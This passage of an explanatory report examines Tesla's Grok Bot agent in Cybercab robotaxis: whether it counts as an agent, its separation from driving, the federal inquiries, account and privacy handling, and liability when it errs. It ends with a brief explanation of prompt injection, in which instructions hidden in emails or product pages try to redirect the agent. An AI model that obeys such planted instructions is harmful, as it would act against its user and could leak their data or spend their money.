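Nobody seems to have published scores for Grok Bot. It most resembles Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which could also operate a computer, and Grok Bot would presumably score at least as high. Judging by the Waymo scores, the software driving a Cybercab seems to be an agent too, with more autonomy than Grok Bot and a much narrower job.

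*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades only an agent's autonomy, based on the role left to the user. At level 1, the user is an operator, who makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who shares the work and can take over at any time. At level 3, the agent leads and consults the user about preferences. At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a password or permission for an important step. At level 5, the user can only watch the agent and switch it off.

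Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision. A developer can make a very capable agent constantly ask for permission, or let a simple one run unattended. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to help companies decide how tightly to govern agents they build for themselves.

For someone at a desk, Grok Bot mixes level 2, because the user can take over its browser, with level 4, because the user also receives approval requests. A robotaxi passenger probably can't see the agent's computer, so they are closer to a level 4 approver.

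Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, sets minimum requirements that a system must meet before it can be graded. It must make a lasting, observable change to its environment, pursue a goal through several planned steps, and keep a record of its situation between interactions. One of Bent's examples, close to Grok Bot, is a personal assistant that remembers preferences, manages a calendar, plans trips and makes calls. Bent rates it intermediate on everything except learning, where it barely reaches the threshold.

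### Where the definitions disagree

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of the properties that make up agency, whereas Feng and colleagues separate the two. If Tesla made Grok Bot ask the passenger before every click, it would become less of an agent on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account. On Feng and colleagues' account, it would lose autonomy but keep the same agency, because it could still form and carry out the same plans. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses the two terms almost interchangeably, mainly because autonomy is the only part of agency that its experiments vary.

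They also differ over chatbots and memory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit ChatGPT-3.5 with some efficacy because its replies influence what people do, while Bent rules out basic chatbots. Bent also requires memory that lasts between interactions, which Feng and colleagues do not. They define an agent as software that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment. Under that definition, even the version of Grok that folds a car's mirrors is an agent.

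Other writers use much stricter definitions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five things, including a standing intent and some appraisal of significance, and classes some systems that act for a user as "delegated systems" rather than agents. Lassiter and Bent describe a scale by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind that reserves "agent" for fully autonomous AI, which would exclude any system that stops for approval.

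The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, makes a different distinction, between AI agents and "agentic AI". *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, and agentic AI as several agents that coordinate on longer and more open-ended work. By these definitions, a single Bot would be an AI agent, while a chief-of-staff Bot that hands jobs to specialists would be agentic AI.

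### Four tests

Most of these definitions draw on some combination of four questions:

- Does the system act on anything outside the conversation?
- Does it choose its own intermediate steps?
- Does it continue without further prompting?
- Does it keep information from one task to the next?

A narrow system can still be an agent, so generality is not on the list. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count AlphaGo as an agent, though it only plays the board game Go.

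An agent's ability to act outside the conversation and choose its own steps matters most, because even a kitchen timer can continue without prompting and a thermostat can remember its settings. Grok could set location-based reminders before Grok Bot came to Tesla's cars, according to IT之家. These reminders go off without another request, but the user decides in advance everything they do.

The questions apply to individual requests as well as to products. An agent can do a job that needs no agency. The table shows what five requests would require of the system.

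| Request | Acts outside the conversation | Chooses its own steps | Continues without prompting | Draws on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about the news | No | Few or none | No | No |
| Fold the mirrors and set the temperature | Yes, in the car | No | No | No |
| Add a named product to a cart | Yes | A few | Briefly | Not necessarily |
| Choose and order dinner for under $25 | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to any approval | Probably |
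| Finish a report after the passenger gets out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |

### From answering a question to finishing a report

The original chatbot in Tesla's cars only answered questions. A driver who asked it for more heat got information about the temperature, according to ArenaEV.

The 2026 Summer Update let Grok operate the car itself. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab fleet grows in Austin ahead of launch event* (2026) reproduces a 26 August post in which Merritt lists the commands he gave together: fold the mirrors, set the wipers to top speed, set the temperature to 65 degrees, open the self-driving app and open the glovebox. Tesla's release notes also list phone calls, queuing music and searching the car's control menu. These features were in owners' cars, whereas a Cybercab has no folding mirrors or glovebox.

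Handling five commands at once is a difficult language task because the software has to split up what the driver said and match each part to a function of the car. But Merritt chose all five actions himself. If he had said "get ready for the car wash" and Grok had worked out that it should fold the mirrors and keep the wipers off, Grok would have chosen the steps.

The Amazon cart is a borderline case. The system had to pick a product, and if it used Amazon's website, it also had to choose each click. With a connector, one structured request might have been enough, and the finished cart would look the same either way.

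Controlling a device from far away doesn't make a voice assistant an agent. Basenor's *Grok Can Now Control Smart Home Devices Remotely* (2026) reports that in August Merritt used Grok Bot to start a robot lawn mower 50 miles away, and it responded in three seconds. That was still a single command, like folding a car's mirror.

Ordering dinner for under $25 is much more demanding. The agent has to find restaurants that deliver to the right address, compare their menus, add the fees and tip, and pick something cheaper if the total is too high. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that such constraints make a goal more complex. The closest published example is Go, a shopping assistant that the delivery company Gopuff built on Grok. A customer can describe a game-day party and Go will fill a cart for it, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI and Gopuff help you shop for more stuff* (2026), though it can only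 choose items that Gopuff sells.

Grok Bot may also be able to pay for things. Basenor's *Grok Bot Can Now Buy Things Online* (2026) describes an August video from Whole Mars Catalog in which the agent uses a single-use card number supplied through the payment company Stripe. This evidence is one enthusiast's demonstration, reported on a shop's blog. Nobody seems to have reported sitting in a Tesla, giving the agent a budget and letting it choose a meal.

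An agent that finished a report after the ride would pass all four tests. The passenger might ask for a summary of last month's sales and then get out. Grok Bot would have to find the figures, decide what to include, write the summary and deliver it, perhaps in a format it had learned from earlier reports. The end of the ride wouldn't have to interrupt this work, because the agent doesn't run in the car. But there is no public report of anyone doing this from a robotaxi, and Tesla has not explained what happens to an unfinished job when the car signs the passenger out.

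### The argument for calling it an agent

The argument that a Cybercab passenger has access to an agent can be set out as follows:

1. A system that acts outside the conversation, chooses its own steps, continues without prompting and keeps information between tasks is an agent.
2. Grok Bot does all four.
3. The Grok Bot in the Cybercab is the same product, with those abilities intact.
4. So the passenger has access to an agent.

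The opening premise fits the definitions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Bent. It doesn't fit the one from Morris and colleagues, because Grok Bot asks for approval and so isn't fully autonomous. The stricter minimum in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* is harder to apply. A Bot that watches an inbox every day and decides which messages deserve attention might meet it, but one that only runs errands might not. The last two definitions are reasonable, but they exclude most of the products that people now call agents.

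The best evidence for the claim about Grok Bot's abilities comes from people using it at a desk. In VelvetShark's search for a jewelry repairer, for example, the Bots planned the research themselves and drew on stored notes.

VelvetShark's results also give a rough idea of how much help Grok Bot needs. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent with no help, then with increasing amounts until it reaches a chosen success rate. Grok Bot completed about 60% of VelvetShark's 67 jobs alone, and about 81% counting those it finished with help. It would therefore meet a required rate of 50% alone but would need its user's help to meet one of 80%. VelvetShark did not design the test for this purpose, and the jobs reflect one person's work.

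An agent's ability to carry out a task is separate from its ability to know when to stop. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses Reuth Mirsky's scale, on which a level 2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks and a level 3 agent can also recognize that a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person. The paper places its own agents, which sent email and managed files, at level 2. In VelvetShark's test, Grok Bot reported the broken data service but published a post on X by mistake.

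The least certain premise is that the Cybercab has the full product. Tesla's invitation to talk to "your" Grok bot suggests that it does, and so does the agent's design, since the car mainly has to pass on the request. But Tesla could use the same name for a more limited agent in its cars, such as one that can't make purchases or that needs a spoken "yes" at every step. Merritt's trial shows that the agent can act outside the conversation when used from a robotaxi. It provides little evidence about whether the agent can plan, and none about whether it keeps working after the ride. The conclusion is probably true, but the evidence for it comes more from what Grok Bot does elsewhere than from reports of its use in a Cybercab.

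### Could an older voice assistant have done the same?

A skeptic could point out that the tasks people have shown so far are not new. InsideEVs' *Tesla's Grok AI Has Landed. Here's What We Know* notes that drivers could ask some cars to navigate, find a charger or adjust the climate for years before Grok. Alexa could add a product to an Amazon cart long before Grok Bot existed.

Adding one item to a cart in a demonstration doesn't show that a system is an agent, because an assistant with a built-in shopping command could do the same. Bent also notes that two systems with similar designs can differ in whether they count as agents, depending on how their developers implement them. SpaceXAI's description of its product therefore isn't enough to show whether it is an agent.

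But the objection doesn't show that Grok Bot lacks the further abilities. An older assistant carries out commands that a developer has prepared, and usually fails when a request falls outside them. Grok Bot can attempt a job on a website that nobody has connected to it, as it did with customer-support software in the Latent Space review. A better trial in a robotaxi would use a request that no one is likely to have programmed, such as finding which of three shops can deliver a particular cleaning product by Friday at the lowest price, then adding it to that shop's cart. If one shop had sold out and the agent had to recover, the trial would be a better test of its ability to plan.

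### Can one product be both?

Another objection, which is largely correct, is that software can be both, because "voice" describes how the passenger gives an instruction and "agent" describes what the software does with it. Tesla owners speak to Grok Bot through Grok's voice mode, and people with a keyboard type instructions to the same agent.

The phrase "an agent rather than a voice assistant" makes sense only if "voice assistant" is used narrowly to mean software that answers spoken questions and carries out single, predefined commands. The everyday meaning is broader, so "an agent that passengers can speak to" would be more accurate. One conversation may also involve both kinds of software. For example, Grok's voice mode could answer a question about the weather and then pass a shopping request to a Bot without the passenger noticing.

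### Alexa+ and Gemini

Tesla's competitors are also adding agent-like abilities to their assistants. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa based on large language models. Amazon's examples included booking a restaurant table and using a website to arrange an oven repair, then telling the customer when it was done. Arranging the repair would pass at least the tests for acting outside the conversation, choosing steps and continuing without prompting. In January 2026 BMW said its iX3 would be the first car with an assistant built on Alexa+ technology.

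In November 2025, Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini in Android Auto, its system for using a phone through a car's screen. Drivers could ask Gemini to find a restaurant along their route, summarize and answer messages, or look up an address in their email. Most of these are short tasks that end with an answer, a message or a new destination. They require more interpretation than older voice commands, but much less independent work than finishing a report.

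Both companies have probably added features since. Judging by those announcements, the clearest difference between Grok Bot and Gemini in the car is that Grok Bot has its own computer and can keep using it after the conversation ends. Grok Bot differs less from Alexa+, because Amazon also described tasks that continue in the background, although its oven repair example was for the home.

### What the label tells a passenger

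For a passenger, "agent" mainly means that a request can have effects beyond the car. Grok Bot may change something in an outside account, take steps the passenger didn't specify, and keep working after the ride ends. Passengers therefore have reason to give it fuller instructions than they would give a voice assistant, including a spending limit and anything it must not do.

A passenger can't tell from the label "agent" how often the system succeeds or when it will ask permission. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) criticizes product descriptions of agents as so ambiguous that readers can't tell whether even a simple prompt-and-response system would count. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which people were unsure what an agent could do and when they needed to take over. Some hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't predict how far it would go.

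A Cybercab passenger has the same problem, and has less to look at than someone at a desk. Before asking Grok Bot to order dinner, the passenger would find it more useful to know whether it will read out the total and wait for a "yes".

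## What the agent has to do with the driving

Full Self-Driving (FSD) drives the Cybercab, and nothing published suggests that Grok Bot has any part in steering, braking or choosing a lane. In June, two months before Grok Bot's release, Tech Times' *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (2026) reported that a larger Grok model was arriving in Tesla's cars. The article describes Grok as the assistant behind "Hey, Grok" and FSD as a separate system that the new model left unchanged.

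In an owner's car, Grok can still set the destination for the driving software. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a support page for owners, explains that the software tries to reach the chosen destination by following curves, negotiating intersections, making turns, and entering and exiting highways. In the coffee demonstration in September, Grok set the route to a Starbucks but did not affect how FSD drove there.

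Tesla has not published a list of what Grok may and may not do in a Cybercab. For owners' cars, Tesla's support page still said in April 2026 that Grok "does not issue commands to your vehicle". The Summer Update changed that, and Autocar Philippines' *Tesla Grok AI gets new update, can now control more car funtions* notes that Tesla's documentation now includes vehicle commands among Grok's abilities. None of the reported commands sets the car's speed or tells it when to brake, and there is still no evidence that Grok drives a Tesla.

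The agent's design also suggests that it doesn't drive the car. Grok Bot works on a computer in a data center and can take minutes to finish a task, whereas driving software has to react in a fraction of a second, with or without a phone signal. An agent like this could at most pass an instruction to FSD.

### The chauffeur promise and the rear camera

Musk has promised owners a feature that would let them direct FSD by voice through Grok. In June 2026 a user on X asked for voice control of FSD, and Basenor's *Tesla Confirms Grok Will Take FSD Driving Commands Soon* quotes Musk as replying that it would take "about 3 months or so". IT之家's *马斯克：Grok语音控制特斯拉FSD功能将在3个月左右推出* (2026) gives the example of an owner telling the car to go to a hardware store and reverse into the parking space by the entrance. At the time, drivers had to use the turn signal to get FSD to take a different turn, and the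 screen offered only a few choices about where to park.

In July an owner who posts as ChrissGPT wrote that FSD would be at least twice as useful in residential areas if people could direct it as they would a driver, down to the lane or the driveway. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, answered "Working on it." IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能* (2026) compared the planned feature to talking to a personal chauffeur. It also speculated that robotaxi passengers might one day use it to add a stop, change the route or name the building where they want to get out. Tesla had given no release date for the feature.

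Musk's three months ended around 20 September, and Grok Bot officially reached owners' cars on the 22nd. Grok Bot is not the promised feature, though the timing makes the two easy to confuse. Choosing a destination by voice is not that feature either, because Grok could already add stops and change routes after Tesla's 2025 holiday update. There seem to be no reports up to early December that Tesla has released voice control of FSD.

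Even if it does, FSD would presumably still do the driving. If an owner said "turn left at the stop sign," FSD would have to judge when the gap in traffic was big enough.

Victor reports that Yun-Ta Tsai said Grok had programmed the Cybercab's rear-camera view. This remark concerns another use of Grok, as a coding tool for Tesla's engineers. Code that Grok helped write can run in a car without Grok, so the remark is no evidence that the passenger's agent can see through the cameras, let alone influence the driving. The claim also rests on Tsai's word, and it is unclear how much of the code Grok wrote.

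### What a passenger can change by speaking

Tesla's rider guide of 4 September lists no voice commands, even for the lights. Riders control the accent lights in the app and turn on the dome lights by touching the lens.

Tesla may have added spoken controls almost immediately. According to *真是位大美女！以至于有人说“都看你了，没注意到过程* (星辰失控者, 2026), a Chinese social-media post about a Cybercab ride, Tesla told passengers through its app on 6 September that Grok could handle most of what they needed. The post lists the air conditioning, media, navigation, windows and doors. It explains that many passengers had got in and looked for buttons or tried to plan a route.

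This is a single unconfirmed post, but it fits Tribuna's report that the Cybercab had voice functions for the cabin from September. Tesla already had most of the necessary software. Tesla's *Voice Commands*, a help page for owners, lists commands for locking the doors, changing the volume and skipping a song. So the Cybercab probably had some spoken controls before the agent arrived, handled by Grok's ordinary voice mode. The table compares the guide with the evidence for speech.

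| What the passenger wants to change | Control given in the 4 September guide | Evidence that speech works in a Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Touchscreen or app | The post by 星辰失控者 |
| Music | Touchscreen | The same post |
| Windows | Switches under the screen | The same post |
| Doors | Touchscreen, app or door lever | The same post |
| Destination | App | Unclear: the post mentions "navigation" |
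| Pulling over | Touchscreen, app or Stop button | None |
| Speed or lane | None | None |

"Navigation" is the hardest entry to interpret. It could mean that a passenger can ask Grok for a new destination, which would contradict the guide, or only that Grok can move the map and answer questions about the route. There don't seem to be any published accounts of a rider changing a Cybercab's destination by voice.

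### Coffee, pulling over and going faster

Suppose a passenger orders a coffee through Grok Bot and then says, "Take me to the coffee shop you ordered from." The agent should be able to identify the shop, because it placed the order. Changing the trip is a separate step in a different company's system. The Robotaxi service has to accept the new address, which must be inside the service area, and then FSD has to drive there.

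Grok can set the route itself in an owner's car, but the only documented way to change a Cybercab's destination is for the passenger to edit it in the app. Nobody has reported a link between Grok Bot and Robotaxi bookings, so the safest assumption is that the agent can supply the address and the passenger has to enter it. Tesla could let Grok change the destination without giving it any role in the driving, since passengers can already do this in the app.

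"Pull over" is different because the passenger might need it urgently. Tesla doesn't list speech among the ways to request it. A passenger could touch Support and tell a human representative that something is wrong, but the guide doesn't present that as a way to stop the car.

Even if Grok responded to "pull over," a button would be better in an emergency. Grok could mishear a frightened passenger or lose its connection to the data center. A car that obeyed any voice could also stop when someone said "pull over" in a podcast playing inside it.

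There is no documented way to make a Cybercab drive faster. The guide lists no speed setting, and without an accelerator the passenger can't override the software as an owner could. Grok might answer a request to speed up politely, or explain why the car is going slowly, but its reply wouldn't show that it had passed anything to FSD.

Trips can also be slow for reasons that no speed setting would fix. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, describes a rider whose short trip to the Domain, a district of Austin, took over an hour because the car couldn't use highways. A chauffeur could have taken the highway when asked, but Grok had no reported way to lift the restriction.

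### Who has to watch the road

The steering wheel matters because Tesla expects the person behind it to supervise the car. In *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, Tesla tells owners to stay alert, keep their hands on the wheel at all times and maintain control of the car. It adds that these features need active supervision and do not make the car autonomous. An owner who asks Grok Bot to rearrange the afternoon's meetings therefore has to keep watching the driving while deciding which meeting to move, and must notice and take over if FSD makes a mistake.

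The 2023 Model X edition of Tesla's *Owner's Manual* warns drivers to avoid adjusting settings on the touchscreen while the car is moving. Speaking partly solves this older problem because drivers can ask for a lower temperature while keeping their eyes on the road, though talking may still distract them.

Strayer, Cooper, Turrill and colleagues (2016) measured the mental workload of using a car's voice system while driving in *Talking to Your Car Can Drive You to Distraction*. They had 257 people use the system in one of ten 2015-model cars, practice with it for five days, and then take the test again. The researchers rated workload on a scale from 1 (only driving) to 5 (driving while memorizing words and solving arithmetic problems). The systems averaged 3.34 and ranged from 2.37 to 4.57. Practice didn't remove the extra load, and some of it persisted after the driver had finished talking.

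These results apply only roughly to owners. The participants were steering for themselves, so the results don't show how an agent affects someone supervising FSD. The study also measured workload, not crashes, and the cars had much cruder voice systems than Grok. Workload rose with a system's complexity and the time an interaction took, so an agent could lower or raise it. Grok may understand a request the first time, where an older system needed several attempts. But people can ask Grok Bot for much longer and more complicated jobs, such as ordering dinner within a budget, and then have to consider its questions.

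The results don't apply to a Cybercab passenger, who has no driving to be distracted from. A passenger can spend the whole ride absorbed in email without making the car less safe, provided they stay properly seated and buckled up. The same is true in a driverless Model Y, even though it has a steering wheel. In Tesla's Bay Area cars, where an employee supervises from the driver's seat, a passenger's conversation with Grok could be a minor distraction for the employee, much like a phone call in the back of a taxi.

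Because the Cybercab has no steering wheel, its passengers also have fewer ways to correct mistakes. If Grok picks the wrong Starbucks in an owner's car, or FSD heads into the wrong lane, the owner can take over. A Cybercab passenger can change the destination in the app or ask the car to pull over, but can't steer. Any future feature that lets Grok direct the driving would therefore need to be more reliable in a Cybercab than in a car with a driver.

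### The federal inquiries

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has opened two inquiries that cover the Cybercab, but neither is about Grok Bot. One is about whether Tesla was entitled to certify a car without ordinary controls, and the other is about speeding in school zones.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks afterward whether they meet federal safety standards. The agency opened its certification inquiry on 3 September, the day the Cybercab entered service. The opening document, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), says the agency will examine the process and technical data Tesla relied on, including the extent to which Tesla decided that some standards don't apply to the car. NHTSA put the number of vehicles at about 1,000, although Texas listed only 45 Cybercabs at the time.

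A week later, NHTSA legally ordered Tesla to answer its questions. Lambert's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026) describes 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. Lambert thinks Tesla will probably argue that rules written for human drivers were never meant for a car that does all the driving itself.

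One difficulty for that argument is the wording of the brake standard, which requires "a foot control", as Rivers (2026) notes in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. NHTSA also asked about mirrors, about turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and about whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. If it had, removing them could conflict with a rule against disabling required safety equipment.

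NHTSA is rewriting several of these standards, including those for brake pedals and rearview mirrors. But the agency has said the existing ones stay in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

The original deadline was 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla responded, but Rivers reported on 6 November that the public version is one sentence stating that the entire file is confidential. Outsiders therefore can't judge Tesla's reasoning, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion since.

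The school-zone inquiry is at an earlier stage. On 23 September NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Cybercabs and Model Ys, exceed the posted limit in active school zones when the automated driving system is engaged. The petitioner linked to three videos. The agency opened a review on 9 October. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes or injuries.

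NHTSA was deciding whether to grant the petition, so Wilson slightly overstated the matter by writing that the agency was investigating the fleet for speeding. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, more accurately describes a possible probe. NHTSA does not seem to have announced a decision by early December.

NHTSA mentions neither Grok nor voice control in the documents that opened the two inquiries, and it opened both before Tsai announced the agent. The school-zone allegation is about the automated driving system, so a finding against Tesla would concern FSD. The certification inquiry could affect the agent indirectly. If NHTSA concluded that the Cybercab didn't meet the standards and Tesla had to withdraw it, passengers would lose Grok Bot in that car but could still use it in a Model Y robotaxi.

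## Personal accounts in a shared car

Grok Bot needs access to a passenger's accounts to act for that person, and the same car may pick up a stranger a few minutes after the ride. An owner's Tesla mostly carries people the owner knows, but a robotaxi has to connect each customer to the right accounts and disconnect them after the ride, several times a day.

### Signing in and out

Tesla knows from the booking who the customer is, but the agent needs a separate login because the passenger's Bots belong to a Grok or Cursor account. Tesla hasn't explained how a Cybercab gets that login. The car could load it with the passenger's Tesla profile, or the passenger might have to enter it on the touchscreen.

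In owners' cars, Tesla let people use the Grok chatbot either in guest mode, without an account, or signed in, with their conversations synced across devices. Guest mode would be enough for a question about the news, but not for a request involving the rider's Amazon cart.

The profile fault that Tesla repaired just before the launch shows that this link can fail. The fault kept passengers from using their own profiles. Loading the previous passenger's profile would have been much worse, but nobody seems to have reported that happening.

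Only Tribuna reports how a passenger's session ends. It says the session closes as soon as the passenger gets out, so later riders cannot see their data, purchases or conversations. Tribuna doesn't name a source for this, and the two Tesla posts it prints don't mention it. The claim is plausible because Tesla was already doing something similar. Passengers may have to log in to use a music or video service on the screen, and Tesla promises in its rider guide to remove their data from the Cybercab when the trip ends.

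Tesla has not said what triggers the sign-out, or what happens if the passenger gets out briefly during a ride. A passenger might step out, fetch a suitcase from the trunk and only then end the trip in the app. If the accounts stayed signed in until then, a companion still in the other seat could keep talking to the agent.

An early version of Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* forbids customers to book for someone else and requires them to stay with their guests for the whole ride. This reduces the problem because, if customers follow the rules, the person whose accounts are signed in is always in the car.

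### What stays on the agent's computer

Signing out of the car does not sign the agent out of Amazon, because that login is stored on the agent's cloud computer. According to SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps*, files and logins stay there between tasks so that users don't have to sign in each time. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* add that deleting a Bot may leave its files, logins and scheduled jobs behind.

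| Data | Where it is | After the ride |
|---|---|---|
| Login to a music or video service | The car | Tesla removes it when the trip finishes |
| Login to Grok | The car, during the ride | The car signs the passenger out, according to Tribuna |
| Website login that the agent uses | The agent's cloud computer | Stays until the user signs out or the website ends it |
| Permission to use Gmail | Cursor's servers | Stays until the user disconnects it |
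| The agent's files and memories | Cursor's cloud | Stay until the user deletes them |
| Pickup, destination and route | Tesla's records | Tesla keeps them for as long as it considers necessary |

The next passenger shouldn't be able to reach any of this. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* explains that each user's virtual machine has its own memory and operating-system kernel, and that no other user can reach it. This protects users from one another on the company's servers, but it would not help if the car failed to sign someone out, because the next rider would then be using the previous rider's agent. All of a user's Bots share one computer, so one session left open in the car could expose every account the agent can use.

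A passenger who wants to withdraw the agent's access has to do it outside the car. SpaceXSI tells users to sign out of websites on the cloud computer, remove connectors, revoke the connectors' permission in the original service and delete sensitive files.

### The microphone, the camera and training

Tesla published its privacy terms for the service before its cars had the agent, and the terms don't suit a talking agent well. The *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, as of April 2026, tells riders that their conversations are private, that the microphone is off until needed, and that the car transmits sound only when a rider contacts support or needs help in a safety event. A passenger who talks to Grok also sends sound out of the car, but the notice has no category for this. The closest it comes is listing "voice command processing" among the many kinds of work that Tesla may give to other companies.

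The September rider guide keeps the same two exceptions, support calls and safety events, but Tesla now describes the audio as associated with the rider's account. A support operator may also review a short recording of the moments around a safety event. Tesla's older notice said that safety-event sound was processed inside the car and not associated with an account.

Tesla wrote that conversations with Grok in owners' cars remain anonymous to Tesla. It has not repeated that promise for robotaxis, where it knows who booked each ride. If the Cybercab responds to "Hey, Grok", its microphone must stay on during the ride to detect that phrase. Tesla hasn't said whether the orange microphone mark would be visible the whole time.

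The terms for the cabin camera are clearer. During a ride, Tesla uses it to check how many people are in the car, to help with support calls and to respond to emergencies. Afterward, Tesla uses it to check for litter and lost property. Riders can choose to share more footage to help Tesla improve the service, and Tesla doesn't link that footage to their accounts. There is no sign that Grok Bot has access to this camera.

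Tesla sets no fixed period for keeping personal data, but promises to keep it for as short a time as possible and not to sell it. Once a passenger directs information to another company, that company's terms apply.

Here the other company is SpaceXSI, whose terms are much broader. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, let users keep ownership of what they say to Grok but give the company a permanent right to use it, including their voice, for any purpose. Logged-in users can refuse to have their conversations used for training, but people who use Grok without logging in, where that is possible, grant the company full rights to train on what they provide. Guest mode may therefore hide a passenger's name while removing a choice that an account would give them. Deleting a conversation on request can take up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires the company to keep it.

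SpaceXSI says the training setting for Grok Bot is in the user's Cursor account, so a passenger who opted out in Grok may not have opted out for the agent. SpaceXSI also says Grok Bot can't be used in Cursor's older privacy mode because the agent has to store data.

Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a researcher found SpaceXAI's coding assistant, Grok Build, copying developers' entire codebases to the company's cloud storage. This was far more data than the tool seemed to need, and some of it may have included passwords. The company promised to delete the data. Grok Build is a different product from Grok Bot, and nobody has reported the same fault in Grok Bot, but the episode is a reason not to treat the company's description of its data handling as proof of what its software does.

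### Who pays for a mistake

Both sets of terms make the user responsible for what the agent does. Cursor's terms go further, making customers responsible for every action Grok Bot takes, including those they didn't intend or authorize, and for any resulting charges. Cursor accepts liability only for losses directly caused by its own gross negligence or willful misconduct.

SpaceXSI caps what it will pay at $100 or the amount the user has paid the company, whichever is greater, with the same two exceptions. Someone who had paid $200 a month for three months could recover at most $600. SpaceXSI acknowledges that some states don't allow such limits, so a court might not enforce all of them.

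Tesla's terms were similar when the service launched in June 2025. Slashdot's *Tesla begins driverless robotaxi service in Austin Texas* quotes a clause that limits Tesla's liability to the price of the ride or a fixed sum, whichever is greater, and excludes lost data and lost time. Tesla wrote that clause for a taxi ride and may have changed it since.

Cursor's terms also fit a taxi poorly. They permit customers to use Grok Bot for "internal business purposes", which describes preparing a sales report better than ordering an iced coffee. Nothing suggests that Cursor objects to personal errands, and SpaceXSI's own instructions cover shopping, but the lawyers evidently wrote the terms with business users in mind.

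Suppose two friends share a Cybercab that is signed in to one friend's account, and the other says as a joke, "Grok, email my boss that I quit." SpaceXSI documents that a Bot has no identity of its own and acts as the person who is signed in, so the email would come from the account holder.

Whether the agent would obey is unknown. Neither company has announced that Grok can tell passengers' voices apart, and Wilson noted at the launch that Tesla had not addressed unauthorized commands. SpaceXSI has addressed the same problem in group chats, where the Bot accepts an approval only from the person who made the request. In a car, the agent would probably receive the friend's words as the account holder's own message, so a friend who could give an order could perhaps also approve it.

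The account holder would bear the loss. SpaceXSI holds users responsible for everything that happens under their account and forbids them to let others use it. The account holder might have a claim against the friend, but that would be between the two of them. Cursor also requires Grok Bot's users to be at least 18, while Tesla allows guests as young as 13, so a teenager riding with a parent could use the agent despite being too young under Cursor's rules.

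**The agent reads a private email aloud.** With Gmail connected, the agent can search and read the whole mailbox. If a passenger asks for a summary of unread messages, the summary might include a medical result or a salary offer, and a companion would hear it. If the passenger was on a call with Tesla support, the representative might hear it too.

It is not known whether the agent checks who else is in the cabin or warns a passenger before reading something sensitive aloud. SpaceXSI's approval requests can warn that an action will share data outside the chat, but that warning seems to cover sending data somewhere, not reading aloud what the passenger asked to hear. A passenger using the agent on a phone could wear headphones so that others don't hear it.

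The harm here is embarrassment or a broken confidence, suffered by the passenger or whoever wrote the email. SpaceXSI's terms explicitly exclude emotional and reputational harm.

If the ride ends while a task is running, the task can continue in the cloud. According to SpaceXSI's documentation, an unanswered request for approval waits indefinitely if the task began with a message from the user. If the task began as a scheduled job or other background work, the request expires after 30 minutes and the agent doesn't act.

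A passenger who gets out during a restaurant booking can probably finish it on a phone. This assumes that signing out of the car ends only the car's connection, not the job, which Tesla hasn't confirmed. It is also unclear whether a question the agent has asked aloud would appear on the phone. If it didn't, the agent could be left waiting for a "yes" while the passenger assumed the table was booked.

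The agent may also finish a job the passenger no longer wants, such as a coffee order at a shop the car passed three miles ago. Cursor makes customers responsible for monitoring unattended work, so the passenger would pay for the coffee.

**The agent might buy the wrong thing.** The likelihood depends on how the passenger has set up payment. SpaceXSI warns that the agent pays with a card saved in its vault without asking for approval each time, and it tells users who want to approve every payment not to save one. An approval also can't undo a completed purchase.

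Nobody has reported a purchase from a robotaxi, so there is no record of what the agent reads out before placing an order, or whether a passenger can stop an order halfway. If the wrong item arrived, the passenger's best chance of a refund would be the shop's return policy. A bank might not treat the charge as fraud, since the passenger had given the agent both the card and the instruction. SpaceXSI and Cursor would owe nothing unless the passenger could show gross negligence or willful misconduct. Few people would go to court in Texas to show that over a purchase as small as a cleaning product.

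### Prompt injection

All four cases involve an honest mistake or a careless companion, but an outsider can also try to take control of the agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping that an agent will follow them as if its user had written them. A person who opens an email telling them to forward their bank statements knows that the request comes from the sender, whereas a language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text and has to work out which parts to obey.

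An attacker can reach an agent that reads email or shops without being near the car. Anyone can send an email, and strangers write the product descriptions and reviews that a shopping agent reads.

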